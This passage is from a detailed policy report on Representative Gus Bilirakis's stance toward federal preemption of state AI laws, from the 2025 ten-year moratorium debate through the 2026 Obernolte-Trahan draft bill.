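Democrats mainly objected that the committee had approved a ban on state rules before writing any federal ones. Castor told Republicans they were "putting the cart before the horse." Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, wanted Congress to "pass essential national protections, and then deal with preemption." She said states should be free in the meantime to tackle problems such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and automated denials of insurance claims. Kak said the moratorium would "set the clock back" and freeze it there.

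Pallone's statement, which Schrier read for him, cited the House task force's report against the moratorium. He said the report's chapter on preemption found both benefits and drawbacks, and recommended that Congress study the matter and be precise about the scope of any preemption. This was awkward for Obernolte, the task force's co-chair, who cited its work in support of a federal law. Pallone also overstated his case by suggesting that the ban would certainly block laws on how states themselves buy and use AI. Haykel thought the ban was unlikely to block such laws in California and New Hampshire, because it covered only AI in interstate commerce.

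The consumer group Public Citizen, which submitted a statement to the hearing, was blunter about the promised federal law: "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan." It also argued in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless* that state laws could not be stifling AI when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The valuation is weak evidence because Colorado's law was not yet in force and the worry was about much smaller companies.

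Castor also cited a letter that 40 attorneys general had sent to congressional leaders on 16 May. As she summarized it, they argued that states had acted because Congress had not, and listed state laws against AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters, rent-setting algorithms, and spam calls and texts. They asked Congress to reject the moratorium. The signers represented 37 states, Washington, D.C., and two territories, led by the attorneys general of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office. Colorado's attorney general, who would enforce the state's AI Act, thus opposed a moratorium that its governor supported. Florida's attorney general did not sign.

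Attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, but the letter is good evidence that opposition crossed party lines. The Republican attorneys general of Tennessee, Utah and South Carolina all signed it.

### Agreement on a national standard

Trahan agreed with Republicans that a patchwork of state rules "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers." In a table of quotations in *Transcript*, Hendrix (2025) attributes a version of this line to Russ Fulcher, the subcommittee's Republican vice chair. The official transcript and TechTarget's *State AI law moratorium shapes congressional debate* both attribute it to Trahan. She wanted a national framework with "robust protections for Americans and regulatory clarity for innovators", and in 2026 she worked on such a bill with Obernolte.

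Bhargava's position was close to hers. Obernolte counted him as a supporter of the moratorium "with some caveats", but Bhargava never used the word "moratorium" in his spoken testimony. He asked for federal rules to replace state ones, supported mandatory transparency, and warned that having no guardrails could "lead to real societal harm." Opposing the patchwork of state rules therefore did not require supporting the moratorium, which would have ended most differences between state AI rules but created none of the federal duties that Trahan and Bhargava wanted.

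### Bilirakis's interventions

Bilirakis said little during this argument. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the ten-year ban "insane" and said the right length was "zero time." She later ended her questions by saying Congress should put consumers first and discuss "smart regulation" if it was needed. Bilirakis replied that he "couldn't agree more," but he was responding only to that closing remark.

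A few minutes later, just before Castor spoke, Bilirakis said Obernolte was "working really hard on getting legislation done as soon as possible". He said the legislation would be a framework with "smart regulation", again crediting Schakowsky with the phrase. Castor began her reply with the saying about the cart and the horse. When her time ended, Bilirakis called on the next member without answering her.

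Bilirakis spoke longest after Soto said a ban on state laws was untenable because Republican leaders had blocked the previous year's privacy bill. Bilirakis replied that "it goes both ways", because Democratic leaders had blocked a national privacy bill when they controlled the House. He almost certainly meant the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, did not bring it to a vote and said it lacked some of the protections in California's law. Bilirakis said both sides had made mistakes and urged members to get national privacy and AI legislation "across the finish line".

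That bill would have overridden many state privacy laws and replaced them with federal duties on companies. His complaint that party leaders had blocked it suggests he was comfortable with that kind of preemption, as does his praise for Obernolte's framework. Both remarks are consistent with seeing the moratorium as a stopgap until Congress passed a law, which was how Obernolte presented it, but they are equally consistent with wanting to pass the federal law first.

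He did not say which duties smart regulation would include, or whether states should stop enforcing their laws while Congress worked on it. Before the hearing, Keesing and Sunderland had singled him out as "a vocal advocate for children's online safety" and said he should consider how the moratorium would affect state laws on chatbots and algorithms aimed at children. He promised that the committee would "do a lot of good things for our kids" over the following 18 months, but did not say what should protect them until then.

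## The moratorium's defeat and Bilirakis's later positions, May 2025 to December 2026

### Bilirakis's endorsement of the moratorium

Bilirakis had publicly endorsed the moratorium before the hearing of 21 May. In a press release issued just after the markup, he warned of "a fragmented patchwork of rules from each state" that could stifle innovation, confuse companies trying to comply, and hinder national standards. "The moratorium included in this package enables us to achieve that goal," he said, meaning preventing such a patchwork. *Bilirakis Celebrates Four Proposals Making it Into Big Beautiful Bill* (Bakich, 2025) quoted the release on 16 May, and *Florida Rep. Bilirakis Proposals Advance In House Reconciliation Package* (Tampa Free Press) has the same statement. The fact that he did not mention state laws in his opening statement at the hearing was therefore not a sign that he doubted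 the moratorium.

Bilirakis made the usual points about innovation and compliance. He also argued that state rules could "undermine the creation of effective, nationwide standards", which resembles Obernolte's argument that states with their own rules resist a federal law. Bilirakis did not explain how state rules would do this. He said the national standards should "protect both progress and the public", so he was presenting the moratorium as a step toward federal rules, but he did not say what those rules would be or when Congress would write them.

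Both articles credit him with the moratorium. Bakich calls it his "fourth proposal" in the package, and the Tampa Free Press wrote that he "spearheaded" it. This may overstate his role. The other three proposals were health care bills he had written or co-written, including one requiring states to check their Medicaid rolls for dead people every quarter. Neither article names a bill of his behind the moratorium. Guthrie had released the text, and Obernolte did most of the work of defending it. Still, Bilirakis would be unlikely to claim credit for a provision he disliked.

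Bilirakis repeated the claim less directly after the hearing. In his newsletter, *News From Congressman Bilirakis* (2025), he told constituents on 25 May that he was proud that "four of my commonsense provisions" were advancing in the package. He did not list them, but the number matches the press release. He also wrote that "burdensome and conflicting AI legislation stifles innovation". He may have meant European law, since his next sentence was about Europe, but "conflicting" better describes state laws because the EU has a single AI Act.

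### The House vote

House Republicans revised the moratorium before the full House voted on it. The new version applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help states act against child sexual abuse material. The revision did not change the ban's length or the kinds of system it covered, according to the clause quoted by the law firm DLA Piper.

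This version would still have let prosecutors bring charges under state laws that criminalize certain deepfakes. The criminal exemption would not have protected Colorado's AI Act, because the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Hiring software sold across state lines is also plainly in interstate commerce. The exemption might have encouraged harsher state laws, since a legislature that wanted to keep an AI rule could have tried making violations a crime.

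The House Rules Committee rejected a proposal by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium from the bill, so the House never voted on the moratorium separately. It passed the whole package 215 to 214 on the morning of 22 May. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025), 215 Republicans voted yes, two voted no and one voted present. The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins After Several Republicans Oppose* names the three who voted no or present and the two Republicans who did not vote. Bilirakis is not among the five, so he voted yes.

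This vote is weak evidence of his view of the moratorium. The package cut taxes, changed Medicaid and paid for border enforcement, and a Republican who objected to the AI clause could vote against it only by voting against the whole package. Some members may not have known about the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes and said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Bilirakis did know about it, but in his newsletter he defended the package almost entirely on taxes and Medicaid. His press release is much better evidence because he chose to single out the moratorium and gave reasons for it.

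### Defeat in the Senate

After the House vote, Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* noted that Senate Democrats could challenge the moratorium under the Byrd Rule as extraneous to the budget. Some Senate Republicans also disliked it. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had passed a law protecting artists' voices and images from unauthorized AI copies, said in May that "until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium". Like several House Democrats, she accepted preemption in principle but wanted the federal law first.

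Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to solve the budget problem by tying the moratorium to broadband funding. According to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, his text of 5 June required states to pause enforcement of their AI laws for ten years to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). BEAD pays for internet connections in places that lack good service. Cruz's version formally left the choice to each state, whereas the House version banned enforcement outright.

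Whether states had a real choice depended on how much money they would lose by enforcing their AI laws. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions satisfy the Byrd Rule, asked the committee whether those states would lose access to the program's full $42 billion or only to a new $500 million fund. Split evenly, the smaller fund would give each state $10 million, which a large state could easily give up, but few governors would refuse the $840 million that each state would get from the full $42 billion. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 2* (2025) describes the condition as applying to the $500 million.

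At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which Bilirakis had long supported in the House. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

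Senators were less opposed to preemption than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision after his deal collapsed, as did other Republicans who had been ready to accept it. But the vote showed that supporters could not hold a majority for a ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them, even after halving the ban's length.

The amended package returned to the House, which passed it on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Two Republicans voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, according to i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2025). The Clerk of the House recorded no absences, so Bilirakis voted yes again. He had supported the package both with and without the moratorium, which is another reason to treat each vote as weak evidence of his position on the moratorium. In his newsletter of 6 July, he called the final bill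 "a promise kept."

His newsletter of 8 June, sent three days after Cruz released his text, had not mentioned the moratorium either. In it, he told constituents about an AI hearing in another subcommittee, linked to his remarks, and separately promoted his work on children's online safety.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn. On 17 November 2025, news reports said that House leaders were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. Congress passes a version of this bill every year, so it often carries provisions that would struggle to pass alone. In December the House passed the defense bill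 without preemption.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. The order instead gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to an *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) of 17 December. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their remaining BEAD money, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes. The money at risk was what a state had left after paying for its broadband networks.

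The order also told White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws, but to leave state protections for children alone.

Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, opposed both approaches. In November he had said that stripping states of the power to regulate AI was a subsidy to Big Tech. In December he said an executive order could not preempt state legislation, although Congress could in theory. The Floridian reported that he then went ahead with his own plan for state AI legislation, which he called an AI Bill of Rights. It included parental controls on children's use of chatbots and a requirement to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

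DeSantis's legal point is compatible with what Bilirakis had said, since Bilirakis wanted Congress to act. But DeSantis's policy objection, that blocking state rules would leave people unprotected, contradicts Bilirakis's press release. Bilirakis feared that separate state rules would hold back companies and delay a national standard. Under the House moratorium, Florida officials could not have enforced the chatbot rules DeSantis wanted, except where breaking them was a crime.

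Bilirakis does not appear to have responded to DeSantis or commented on the order. In his newsletter of 14 December, three days after the signing, he praised the defense bill and 18 child safety measures that his subcommittee had just approved. Neither that issue nor the 21 December issue mentions the order or state AI laws. He had some reason to avoid the subject, because the president and the governor of his state were on opposite sides. But the newsletters mostly describe his own work, so the omission is weak evidence that he was avoiding it.

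### Preemption in the Kids Online Safety Act

By then most of the subcommittee's work on technology concerned children. Bilirakis held a hearing on a group of online safety bills on 2 December 2025 and introduced his own version of the Kids Online Safety Act three days later. On 11 December, a few hours before the executive order, the subcommittee considered the 18 bills that Guthrie and Bilirakis had announced. The bills included the AWARE Act, on warnings and educational resources about AI, and the SAFE Bots Act, on AI chatbots and minors.

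The Kids Online Safety Act would apply to online platforms that host users' content and encourage people to keep using them. According to Congress.wiki's *Kids Online Safety Act*, these platforms would have to:

- give minors safer default settings and give parents tools to supervise them
- provide a way to report harm
- limit advertising of certain substances to users they know are minors
- pay for an independent audit every year and submit it to the FTC

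In exchange, the bill would preempt state and local laws on the same subject. For example, it would probably preempt a 2025 Vermont law that requires protective default settings for minors on many online services, at least where that law overlaps with the federal duties. Vermont's attorney general could still sue a platform on behalf of residents, after giving notice, but only for breaking the federal rules. The FTC could also enforce those rules the way it enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

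Bilirakis's bill would replace states' own rules with federal ones that state officials could enforce in court. The moratorium would have left Colorado's attorney general unable to enforce the state's AI Act, with no federal rule to enforce in its place.

The exchange could still leave some children with less protection. The Senate's version of the bill allows states to protect minors more strongly than federal law does. Bilirakis's version would be harder for states to add to, and it would also be weaker because it omits the Senate's general duty to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms. A state that thought the default settings were too lax would have to ask Congress to tighten them. Platforms would benefit from having one set of settings nationwide, the same advantage Bilirakis had claimed for national AI standards.

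The effect on chatbots is harder to predict. Character.AI, the company involved in Sewell Setzer's case, let users create and share characters, so its service might count as a platform that hosts users' content. A chatbot that only answers questions probably would not count, so state rules for it would have a better chance of surviving, although a court might have to decide whether those rules concern the "same subject" as the federal act.

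Bilirakis focused mainly on what families would gain from the bills. At the December hearing he said tech companies had "failed to adequately protect children and teens", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's account. At the markup he said, "Families deserve clarity. Parents deserve control," as Bloomberg Government reported in *Bills Aimed at TikTok, Apple Kid Safety Approved by House Panel* (2025). He did not explain in either statement why states should lose the power to go further.

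He also said at the markup that he wanted to "future proof our legislation as new risks and technologies emerge". Future-proofing matters more under preemption, because states usually respond to new risks sooner than Congress does. If a new product harmed children in a way the federal act covered poorly, states might be unable to regulate it themselves.

The bills do show that Bilirakis was willing to place new duties on technology companies, including ones that work on AI. He also co-leads a bill against "stealth bots", programs that hide their identity or pose as human users while collecting data for generative AI. The FTC could seek civil penalties from violators. "Innovation must never come at the expense of those who create original content," he said in his office's announcement, *Bilirakis, Lee, and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth BOT Prohibition Act*. He had warned in May 2025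 about additional obligations on AI developers, but he evidently found this one acceptable. The bill would protect publishers and other copyright owners, who are often businesses themselves, from AI companies that take their work without permission or payment.

### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would stop states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

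The draft differs from the moratorium in scope as well as duration. It would most clearly preempt laws like California's 2025 act on the most advanced models, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A state rule requiring employers to tell applicants about hiring software should survive, because it regulates how a business uses AI. Rules for the companies that build such software are less certain to survive, because a court would have to decide when regulating a finished product amounts to targeting the development of the model inside it.

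Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Their draft addresses part of Trahan's complaint about the moratorium, because it would introduce preemption and federal duties together. But one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

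Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers worried about losing their power to regulate. The three-year limit may not have reassured them much, since the 1998 internet tax ban was also temporary at first.

Bilirakis appears to have taken no public position on the draft. In May 2025 he praised Obernolte for working on a federal framework with "smart regulation", and the draft is the closest Obernolte has since come to producing one. Bilirakis therefore probably supports the general idea, but he may not accept the draft's duties on developers or its narrower scope of preemption.

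Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws by late November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, was arguing that no president or agency could erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Bilirakis's term as subcommittee chair ends with this Congress in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
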